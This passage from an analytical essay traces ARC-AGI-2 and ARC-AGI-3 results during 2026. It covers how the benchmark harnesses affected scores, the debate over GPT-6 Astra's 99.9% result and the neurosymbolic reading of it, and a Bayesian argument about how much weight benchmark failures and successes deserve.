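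The Foundation set up a second leaderboard for systems with custom harnesses, where the scores are self-reported, and warned against treating those scores as evidence of progress toward AGI. It also expected the best harness ideas to be built into the models eventually. Step-by-step reasoning had begun as an outside technique before OpenAI built it into o1. Under the Foundation's rule, the same idea can count as outside help one year and as part of the model's intelligence the next.

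The paper supports the rule with an experiment. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model search its record of earlier moves with Python code. On a version of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, bp35, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. The Foundation concluded that the models could perceive the games well enough, and that gains from a harness do not carry over to games its builders have not seen.

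The first conclusion is sound, but the experiment only weakly supports the second. According to the paper, the Duke team built its harnesses around ls20, ft09 and vc33 and had no access to the other public games at the time. tr87 is not one of those three, although The Decoder called it a known environment. If the team had not seen it, the harness transferred almost perfectly to at least one new game. Transfer would also be hard to detect on bp35, because only two of the 14 people who tried it succeeded, compared with six of 12 for tr87.

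The result also matters for anyone who cited the near-zero scores as evidence against language models in general. With the same weights, Opus 4.6 went from total failure on tr87 to near-perfect play once it could search its own history. On that game, at least, the official setup tested the model without a usable memory of its earlier actions, whereas human players remember theirs automatically.

The Foundation had good reason to exclude harnesses that contain advice about its games. But its minimal setup also excluded a kind of memory that contains no such advice, and in the spring of 2026 nobody had measured how much of the gap this exclusion explained across the whole test. In July, OpenAI published an experiment on that question, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which used cd82 as its demonstration.

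## July to December 2026: both tests are beaten and the harness is disputed

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 began to rise around the start of June, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% about two weeks later. In September, less than six months after the test came out, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

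By then the top scores on ARC-AGI-2 were close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June, GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July and GPT-6 at 95.0% in September, compared with about 60% for the average person. Models that did well on these grid puzzles could do poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where GPT-5.6 scored only 7.8%. Some models still showed this gap in the autumn, including Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, which scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3 in November.

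The table gives the main ARC-AGI-3 results. The Standard scores for models released in October and November come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a press account of the Foundation's December results. The Foundation lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7% without naming the harness. That model scored 81.2% in the Standard harness, so the 97.7% figure presumably comes from the Provider Adapter.

| Month (2026) | System | Harness | Games | Score (%) |
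|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | semi-private | 1.5 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | semi-private | 7.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | semi-private | 30.2 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with two memory settings on | public | 38.3 |
| August | AVO, using Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's | public | 100 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | semi-private | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | semi-private | 99.9 |
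| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Standard | semi-private | 49.8 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Provider Adapter | semi-private | 97.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | semi-private | 81.2 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Provider Adapter (presumably) | semi-private | 97.7 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | semi-private | 70.3 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | semi-private | 100 |
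| December | Tufa Labs' competition entry | its own, offline | private | 72.6 |

### What each harness keeps between moves

A language model has no memory of its own from one move to the next. Before every move, the harness has to send it whatever it is supposed to know about the game so far. A reasoning model also produces two kinds of text at each move: a long stretch of hidden reasoning, and a short visible reply that names the move and may include some notes. The two harnesses treat this material differently:

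| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | thrown away after each move | kept |
| Visible replies and notes | kept | kept |
| When the history gets too long | the oldest part drops out | the provider's software condenses it into a summary |

In the public game cd82, the player has to paint a container to match a small picture. Suppose a model works out in its hidden reasoning on move 10 how the container's direction determines where the paint goes, but its visible reply only names a key. The Standard harness discards that reasoning, so on move 11 the model has to work out the rule again from the record of screens and moves, which it could have avoided by writing the rule in its reply. The Provider Adapter keeps the original reasoning available either way.

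According to OpenAI, the official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 screens. Claude Opus 4.7 had needed 37 actions for the first level of ka59 alone. A model could easily lose the record of how it had won one level while playing the next, unless it kept copying its notes into new messages.

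Until about June, the Foundation's prompt did not explicitly invite models to leave themselves such notes. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that did. The Foundation decided not to retest the six models it had already scored, because this would have cost an estimated $40,000, so nobody knows how much the old wording contributed to the spring's near-zero scores. The old wording was probably not the main cause, because Opus 4.8 apparently had the new prompt and still scored only 1.5%.

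### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

OpenAI found Sol's 7.8% puzzling because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. After watching some of Sol's attempts, OpenAI's researchers suspected the harness. They ran Sol on the 25 public games through the company's own interface with two settings on. One retains the hidden reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off.

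Sol's score on those games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI reports that Sol spent less time thinking before each move, since it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch, and that it followed more coherent strategies. It completed all six levels of cd82, whereas no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two settings, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

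The company tested its own model on public games, but I see no reason in the design to doubt the direction of the result.

 

The two settings contain no information about the games, and OpenAI already used both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. The experiment therefore partly answers the question left open in the spring, by showing that the minimal setup hid much of what Sol could do. Even with memory, though, Sol scored below the average human tester, who got 48% on the public games by OpenAI's estimate from the official records.

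The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the public games, which are easier than the semi-private games Opus 5 was scored on. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the two settings had helped in the same proportion on the semi-private games, Sol would have scored about 22% there, still below Opus 5. The official gap between the two models may not be entirely fair either. The Decoder notes a dispute over whether the Foundation had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

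Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. He ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but called general settings fair if they were "not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and every customer could use them. He acknowledged that this meant testing companies under different settings, but thought that acceptable if the settings and costs were reported clearly. The Provider Adapter follows this principle.

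Before the experiment came out, a reader could easily have taken the 7.8% as a verdict on the model. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the figure scandalous, and incredible both for being good and for being bad. That was reasonable, because the score was five times the June record and still very low.

### Perfect scores on the public games

On August 21, NVIDIA (2026) reported that AVO (Agentic Variation Operators), an agent system running on Claude Opus 5, scored 100% on the public games and completed all 183 levels. NVIDIA had first used AVO to speed up the low-level programs that run on its chips. The system keeps a persistent memory and can write and run code, and a supervisor intervenes when progress stalls. NVIDIA says it adapted AVO to the games by changing only the task-specific tools and the evaluation.

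NVIDIA describes the result as a rise from a 30% baseline. That figure matches Opus 5's score on the semi-private games, so the baseline and the 100% apparently come from different task sets. The gain was still large, because models had completed only six of the 25 public games by late July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 beat five public games that no model had beaten before.

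The public games are a flawed test because anyone can study them and build what they learn into the software. The Foundation had demonstrated this itself with a harness that had as much human knowledge built in as possible. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* shows that this harness scored 95.3% on the public games in April, when no frontier model had reached 1% on the hidden ones. OpenClaw, an agent harness that the Foundation adapted to the games, with memory and tools for running code, scored 5.2% in May.

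In another example, Bedi (2026) reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that an agent using GPT-5.6 completed all 183 levels and left manuals behind. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model, then scored 96.4% by learning from those manuals, which are useful only for playing the same games.

A general memory feature gives a model only what it has found out for itself, so the feature would work just as well in a game that nobody had seen before. Engineering for particular games supplies what people or other models have already discovered, so it can raise the score of a model that has worked out very little. AVO may well be a general system, as NVIDIA says, and running it on hidden games would test that.

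### The two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The Foundation ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published at the model's launch in early September, gives all twelve results. The costs here are rounded, in thousands of dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Adapter score (%) | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
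|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |

The effort setting made almost no difference in the Provider Adapter but a large one in the Standard harness. Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. The Foundation does not explain this. With hidden reasoning switched off, Astra may have reasoned in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, its reasoning would have been hidden and lost after each move.

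The same idea makes the 96.7% in the last row harder to interpret. If "none" means there was no hidden reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve, so the advantage over 35.2% must come mainly from how it handled the visible history.

The higher scores also cost less. On the public and semi-private games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast. All twelve runs still cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize had once set as its limit, and the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. The Foundation had paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

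At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The Foundation had expected that even a model able to solve the games would have to explore much more than a person. It now found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

### Whether the score came from the harness

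On September 6, Constantin (2026) argued in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the 99.9% owed more to the software around Astra than to Astra itself. Her best evidence, in the bottom row of the table, was that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

This shows that the harness mattered more than the effort setting, but not how much the model mattered. Measuring that requires changing the model while keeping the harness the same. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, a difference of 55 points. Changing the harness while keeping Astra at maximum effort added 36 points. Even the worst of Astra's twelve runs, at 17.5%, scored more than twice as high as Sol.

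In OpenAI's July experiment, Sol had the same two kinds of memory, retained reasoning and compaction, and scored 38.3% on games easier than the ones Astra played. If the harness had been responsible for the 99.9%, Sol should have come much closer to it. OpenClaw's 5.2% in May also suggests that the harness was not responsible.

Dividing the 99.9% between the model and the harness makes little sense, because each one's contribution depends on the other. Memory helps a model more when the model makes more discoveries. Astra scored 62.7% without the adapter and needed it to reach nearly 100%, so it is wrong to say the result was "not the model" and also wrong to leave out the harness.

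Constantin also calls the adapter OpenAI's, and Willison described it as OpenAI's "custom" harness. OpenAI designed the memory features, but the Foundation ran the test and has used the same approach with other companies' models. With that approach, the score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8% to 97.5%, a larger gain than Astra's.

She is right to object to the most popular comparison. Many reports, including one by her own outlet, The Next Web, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. The two scores come from different models and different harnesses, so readers who compare them attribute the effect of the new harness to the new model. They could make the same mistake with the Foundation's own list of results, which prints 99.95% and 7.78% in one column without mentioning the harness.

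The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, because both scores come from the Standard harness, the semi-private games and the highest effort setting. An eightfold rise in eight weeks is still remarkable. It came partly from Astra's unusually compact symbolic notes, which are the kind of memory that the Standard harness allows. Astra's 62.7% is also above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester, which is for the easier public games. So even someone who rejects the adapter altogether would have to accept that Astra probably played better than most of the people who took the test.

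Two doubts remain with either harness. The Foundation cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, and under its rules a refinement loop hidden behind OpenAI's interface would count as part of the model. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Astra practised on similar games. The hidden games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones, which should limit the benefit of such practice, but the amount would still affect how well the score measures performance on unfamiliar problems.

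### The December results and the next test

By December the Provider Adapter could no longer separate the best models. GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with it, and several others were above 96%. The Standard harness still showed clear differences, with Claude Fable 5.2 leading at 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%. Kamradt had said in the spring that a smarter model should need less help from a harness. By that standard the models had also improved. The gap between the two harnesses fell from 37 points for GPT-6 Astra to 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and it was apparently about 17 for Fable 5.2.

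The Foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the name Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that this score won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Four teams passed 85%. Their systems run offline, and Faisal reports that all the winning solutions are open source. Researchers can therefore study how these solutions work, which they can't do with the commercial models.

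Because Chen's system ran offline, leaks through a company's servers cannot explain its score. But the result makes a high score on ARC-AGI-2 weaker evidence of general ability. At the end of 2025, nobody had shown that a system built for the puzzles could come close to the top commercial scores. Chen has now done so, if the system is specialized in the way the 2025 winner was. A much smaller network, with 76 million parameters and no earlier training, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard, more than the 31.1% Gemini 3 Pro scored in November 2025, although the task sets may differ.

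Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and Chen came second. ARC Prize (2026) had argued that entrants cannot memorize the games because the deciding set is hidden. The winning score is therefore better evidence than a perfect score on the public games. But it should not be ranked with the Standard scores of commercial models, because entrants could design their own harness for this kind of game, and the private games are a different set. The $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

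Alexis Fox and co-authors won the paper prize for a system that stores everything a model has seen and done and lets the model search that record with code. The system uses the same idea as the Duke University harness, which the Foundation had kept off its official leaderboard in the spring.

In September, ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but did not call it AGI. It noted that it had said when launching ARC-AGI-3 that beating the test would not prove AGI. It added that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not capture how open-ended the real world is. Kamradt had argued in the spring that AGI did not exist because people could solve these games and AI could not, but that argument no longer applied.

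The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones. The organizers compared the skills that ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning and exploration, with those behind the year's AI-assisted proofs in mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They think AI can now work exhaustively through an open problem once someone has stated it formally. ARC-AGI-4 would then have to test what comes before that step.

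## September to December 2026: how skeptics read the success

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Four days later Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, who disagreed, had published his reaction on the day of the release.

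### Marcus's first reaction

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model "pretty impressive" and wrote that several reports suggested a genuine advance. In a footnote, he described the whole post as "VERY tentative", pending more information about how the system works and a closer look at its limits. He may have changed his mind since.

Marcus was most pleased by how Astra had played. ARC Prize had reported that Astra kept track of the games with symbolic world models, meaning explicit descriptions of objects, states and rules that it could use to predict and plan. Marcus had campaigned for such models for nearly a decade, often in the face of hostility. He found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product now created and used them.

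He called the robustness of this ability the key unknown. He may have been thinking of failures like one he described in an earlier post, *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. In an Apple study of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, language models succeeded with a few disks but failed with many, although the same rule works for any number. A similar test for Astra would enlarge or alter games it had already won, much as Melanie Mitchell had proposed for o3. The games test this to some extent, because later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, and Astra finished almost all of them.

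Marcus thought the ARC result was "great and impressive" but not proof of AGI. He expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks and the best performance where answers can be checked. He also worried that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models, and wanted to see it try the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

He complained that enthusiasts had received early access while skeptics had not, and he expected the excitement to fade, as it often had before. The complaint is fair, though ARC Prize must also have had early access, since it published its results on launch day. ARC Prize was not an uncritical enthusiast, as it had argued since 2024 that AGI needs new ideas.

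### What Astra wrote down

The notes that impressed Marcus are easiest to understand from an example. In the game s5i5, the player apparently has to turn a hub and change the lengths of coloured parts by clicking on controls. ARC Prize quotes several of Astra's notes from this game:

| Astra's note | What it means |
|---|---|
| L8: hub q2 (8↓) | This is level 8. The hub is in rotation position 2, presumably with the part of colour 8 pointing down. |
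| Lengths: 14=1 | The part of colour 14 has length 1. |
| extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1 | Lengthen part 8 to 3, pull part 10 back to 2, then shorten part 8 to 1. |
| 14+=(59,11) | The control that lengthens part 14 is at position (59, 11). |

These notes are symbolic in a fairly strict sense, because the number 8 always stands for the same part and operations such as lengthening can apply to any part. Astra can therefore combine separate discoveries into a plan, which Claude Opus 4.7 failed to do in the painting game cd82 in the spring.

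ARC Prize describes the notation as improvised algebraic shorthand, not a full programming language. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and packed in more information. That sounds like an improvement in something models already did, and it gives no particular reason to suspect a new kind of mechanism inside Astra.

A model can also give a correct description and not follow it, as the September study by Mitchell and two colleagues showed for grid puzzles. The evidence that the notes matter is better for Astra, because it won the games. But nobody has published a test that removes or falsifies Astra's notes to see whether it plays worse.

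ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model run its own code in a sandbox. Astra wrote a set of tools for each game, including programs to read the board, model the game's state and search for good moves. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it began with a pathfinding program, then added one for the combat rules and one for the patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

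This is much closer to the hybrid Marcus had asked for, because an ordinary computer runs the rules and exposes the mistakes. But ARC Prize attributes the PRO-LONG results to the model and its tools together, and notes that the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. The 99.9% score came from the Provider Adapter, which gives the model no such sandbox.

### Whether this vindicates Marcus

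Marcus wanted to keep neural networks and combine them with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to variables. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning, the training of large networks on data, should be one tool among many. In a symbolic system, the rule "if A and B are both true, then A is true" holds whatever A and B stand for. GPT-3 once answered that the moon is not made of green cheese, even though the question included the assumption that it is, apparently because the answer depended on the content of the statements rather than their logical form.

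In a September 2025 essay quoted at length by Simanaitis (2025), Marcus suggested building basic concepts such as time, space and causality into a system, so that it has a better starting point for organizing what it encounters. He again recommended a neurosymbolic approach.

The proposal thus claims both that capable systems need explicit models of the world and that they will get these models from machinery that engineers build in. Astra is good evidence that explicit symbols are useful and that a leading model uses them, but it offers much less support for the idea that engineers have to build in the machinery. As far as outsiders can tell, Astra is a trained network that learned to write useful notes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and alignment.

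Marcus's opponents had long expected networks to learn such things. His 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* quotes the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2020 that deep learning would "be able to do everything". The blogger Scott Alexander made a related argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*. He took Marcus to mean that GPT would stay deficient until someone worked out how to add the ability to model the world. Alexander replied that people have world models only in the loose sense that their messy patterns of thought, when they work well, come close to a neat formal model.

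On that view, a network could learn to use symbols in training much as a person learns algebra. Astra's shorthand is roughly what one might expect from a network trained on a great deal of code and mathematics and then rewarded for solving problems. Marcus could answer that people can learn algebra only because their brains already have some machinery for handling variables. That may be true, but it helps his case only if Astra has similar machinery built in, and OpenAI has not disclosed any.

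He had also seen vindication in a company's model in 2025, as the title of his essay that year indicates. That earlier claim had some merit, since models that can hand work to a code interpreter are hybrids in a straightforward sense. Astra's game notes are different, because the same network writes, reads and interprets them. If both cases count as neurosymbolic, almost any capable model will qualify, and we could not infer from its success whether a purely trained network would have failed.

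A year before Astra, Marcus had counted world models among the long-standing problems that GPT-5 still had. The dispute therefore centres on what OpenAI changed between the two models. Marcus has a strong case if OpenAI added a component for storing and applying rules, but the result favours Hinton and Alexander if it mainly trained a larger network for longer. OpenAI has not disclosed enough to settle this, and Marcus complained that he did not know what was inside the model.

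### Near-perfect play with reasoning effort at "none"

In one set of runs, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". If that setting meant Astra produced no hidden text before each move, it must have done its thinking in the visible replies or in the network's internal activity.

If the visible replies were full of shorthand, Astra was still using explicit symbols and had only moved them there. If the replies contained little more than the name of a key, a network had played almost perfectly without writing down a model of the game. It might still have had something like a symbolic model in its internal activity, but the notes would no longer be evidence for it.

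ARC Prize gives the game and frame number for each note it quotes, but not the effort setting, so the examples do not settle the question. Willison, who tried Astra on launch day, found that his version did not support the "none" setting. ARC Prize may have tested a different version or used an option that customers did not have. It would be more informative to switch off hidden reasoning, allow only the name of a move in each reply, and compare the scores.

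Reports about Astra's design make internal computation a more interesting possibility. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that part of the model uses "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer. Such a network passes its internal activity through the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text, so it can do more work on each piece and may need to write fewer steps.

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka treats the details of this design as rumour. He also points out that reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger network may also need fewer written steps. According to an article on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, was still within a factor of two of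 GPT-4's. If so, Astra does not do far more unwritten computation per piece of text than older models did.

A looped transformer is still a transformer, and the loop doesn't add a built-in system of rules. So even if the reports are right, they don't support the neurosymbolic reading. They also don't support the guess that Lukas Donkers, the game developer, made in the spring that whatever beat the test would probably not be a transformer.

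It would also help to know how Astra learned its shorthand, which the notes alone can't show. OpenAI might have trained it on examples of symbolic notes that people had designed, which would be a modest form of building the method in. Or the notation might have emerged because keeping good notes earned more reward.

### What explicit symbols add

Other systems give more direct evidence, because their builders deliberately put the symbols in. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes Schema, a harness that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program. The model tests the program against what has happened so far, corrects it, and uses it to plan.

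With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 38.3% with OpenAI's two memory settings. The comparison somewhat overstates Schema's benefit, because the researchers used a higher effort setting to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Builders can also study the public games in advance. The rise is still large, and it suggests that programs a computer can run and check help a model like Sol.

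Astra then did slightly better on the harder, hidden games without a code sandbox. As with the refinement loops of 2025, a stronger model needed less outside structure. Schema's results support Marcus's view that explicit rules help, but Astra's make it doubtful that engineers must supply a separate system to run them.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger went to the other extreme and removed the neural network. Their solver, AlexNot, looks for a program that describes a puzzle's demonstrations as compactly as possible. In the invented puzzle about falling cells, "move every coloured cell to the bottom" is shorter than a list of every output grid, so it would be the better program. AlexNot finds candidates by evolutionary search, repeatedly varying programs and keeping the more promising ones. Hand-written pattern detectors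 guide the search with Core Knowledge, such as ideas about objects and movement.

AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, or about 16 of 120. It used 30 seconds of processor time per task, at a cost of $0.000035. Its score is about eight times Icecuber's 1.6% and slightly higher than the third-placed team's in the 2025 competition, although that team faced hidden tasks. Purely symbolic methods can evidently do more on these puzzles than the early results suggested, but by September the best commercial model was at 95%.

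Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that had won in 2025. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC's winning score had been 24.03%, so AlexNot may have added about 7.5 points, though the two scores may be from different tasks.

Case and Danger take the gain from combining NVARC with AlexNot as a sign that neural and symbolic methods work better together than either does alone. This is plausible because the two systems probably fail on different puzzles, but combining two neural systems that fail on different puzzles would also help. To show that the symbols made the difference, someone would have to pair NVARC with another neural solver about as strong as AlexNot and see whether the gain was smaller. Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI. They value AlexNot partly because a person can read every step of its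 reasoning, which is a good reason to want explicit symbols even if neural networks turn out not to need them.

### The test makers and other critics

ARC Prize accepted the result with few reservations. It no longer expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI. It also wrote that the games had required AI to build causal models of unfamiliar worlds efficiently and reach goals without instructions, and that Astra "clears this bar".

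ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The games cover only some skills, and Astra is efficient mainly in the number of moves it makes. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity for a human brain would cost about 0.067 cents per game attempted, compared with hundreds of dollars for Astra. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's price covers far more than electricity, but even the testers' fees were far below Astra's cost.

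François Chollet said that progress had been about twice as fast as he anticipated. Hacker News users quoted him in replies to intenex, a commenter who was ready to call Astra AGI. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet had expected a frontier model to saturate it in about a year, depending on how much companies targeted it. According to another commenter, he had made much the same forecast in February, before the release, and had added that scores would "go up fast" if companies aimed at the test directly. So he had never taken the near-zero scores to mean a long wait. OpenAI may have targeted the test, which could explain some of the speed.

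Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported, following The Decoder, that Chollet had also brought forward his forecast for AGI. His statement quoted on Hacker News gives a forecast only for ARC-AGI-3, although he also wrote that the new models would challenge views people had formed by using older ones. In October, Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026) repeated his 2024 remark that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years. That remark predates Astra, so it doesn't show what he thought of the model.

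Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only part of human intelligence. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. That test is close to Chollet's own criterion for AGI, and one convincing example would prove Walsh right.

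Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that AGI has no definition stable enough to measure a system against. She argued that a high score can show that a system performs well on that benchmark, but cannot by itself show that the system has crossed into a different category of intelligence. This is a sound objection to Brockman's claim, and it also means that no low score could have shown how far away AGI was.

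Skeptics also criticized how companies choose which numbers to publish. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy used "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the result improves. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%, which matches the maximum-effort run, and that the company later published a higher figure. The choice of run made little difference on this test, since all six Provider Adapter scores were within about three points of one another.

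## Whether failures and successes were given the same weight

Critics can choose which results to count, just as companies can choose which of their scores to publish. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people ask to be told when AI does some dramatic thing, say afterwards that nobody doubted it would, and then name the next thing. Aaronson says he was among those who got AI wrong, and asks the others why they have not changed their minds.

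He was writing mainly about mathematics. His complaint is easier to check for the ARC tests, because several people wrote down what they thought the low scores meant before there were any high ones.

### A rule for weighing both results

If AI systems' failure on a test supports a hypothesis, their success must count against it. A result supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely under that hypothesis than under its rival. Since systems either fail or succeed, if failure is more likely under the hypothesis, success must be less likely.

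Take claim 2, that language models cannot adapt to new problems, and the rival view that they can. Suppose a reader starts with even odds between them. If claim 2 is true, let a new puzzle test have a 95% chance of surviving for eighteen months, meaning that no model does as well as an average person in that time. On the rival view, let the chance be 60%. These numbers are only illustrative. The probability of claim 2 then becomes:

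```
After survival:  0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) = 0.61
After a fall:    0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.40) = 0.11
```

Treating the two results consistently means using the same assumptions for both, but it does not require giving them equal weight. Survival raises the probability of claim 2 by 11 points, while a fall lowers it by 39. Survival was fairly likely on either view, so it is weak evidence, whereas a fall was very unlikely if claim 2 was true. The usual measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is on one hypothesis than on the other. Survival favours claim 2 by a ratio of about 1.6, and a fall favours the rival by a ratio of 8.

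Models beat both tests well within eighteen months, passing the average person's score on ARC-AGI-2 within eleven months and on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six. The same few companies beat both tests with related methods, so the second result partly repeats the evidence of the first. Applying the ratio of 8 twice, which would cut the probability of claim 2 from 50% to below 2%, therefore overstates the evidence against the claim.

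### When training might explain the success

The most serious doubt about the high scores is contamination, which here includes training on puzzles closely related to the hidden ones. Suppose that targeted training would beat the test in 30% of cases even if claim 2 were true. The chance of survival under claim 2 then drops from 95% to 70%, and both results lose force:

| | Claim 2 after survival | Claim 2 after a fall |
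|---|---|---|
| Training rarely beats the test (5%) | 61% | 11% |
| Training often beats the test (30%) | 54% | 43% |

A skeptic who assumes that a company could beat the test simply by practising can fairly say that a success proves little, since it only lowers the probability from 50% to 43%. But on the same assumption, the earlier failure also proves little. It moves the probability by just four points, because companies may not have practised enough.

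A skeptic could reasonably treat the first low scores as reliable and only the later scores as suspect, because the first presumably came before anyone had trained for the new test. Yarrow Bouchard made a similar argument in April 2025, that a model which needs special training has already failed to generalize. A low score without practice is fair evidence about a particular model at the time of the test. But people drew conclusions from the low scores about slow progress, the year 2030 and the need for a new paradigm, and the scores support those conclusions only weakly unless the test stays hard for later models.

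The 30% should also be lower for ARC-AGI-3, where practice on the public games should help less. A test that is hard to practise for gives better evidence whether or not it is beaten. If training had only a 15% chance of beating ARC-AGI-3 under claim 2, the probability of the claim would be 27% after the test was beaten and would have risen to 59% had the test survived.

### Tests chosen because current AI fails them

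The worked example is about survival over time. Most of the quotable numbers, such as o3's 3% and the 0.26% for frontier models, were scores from a test's first weeks, which are much less informative.

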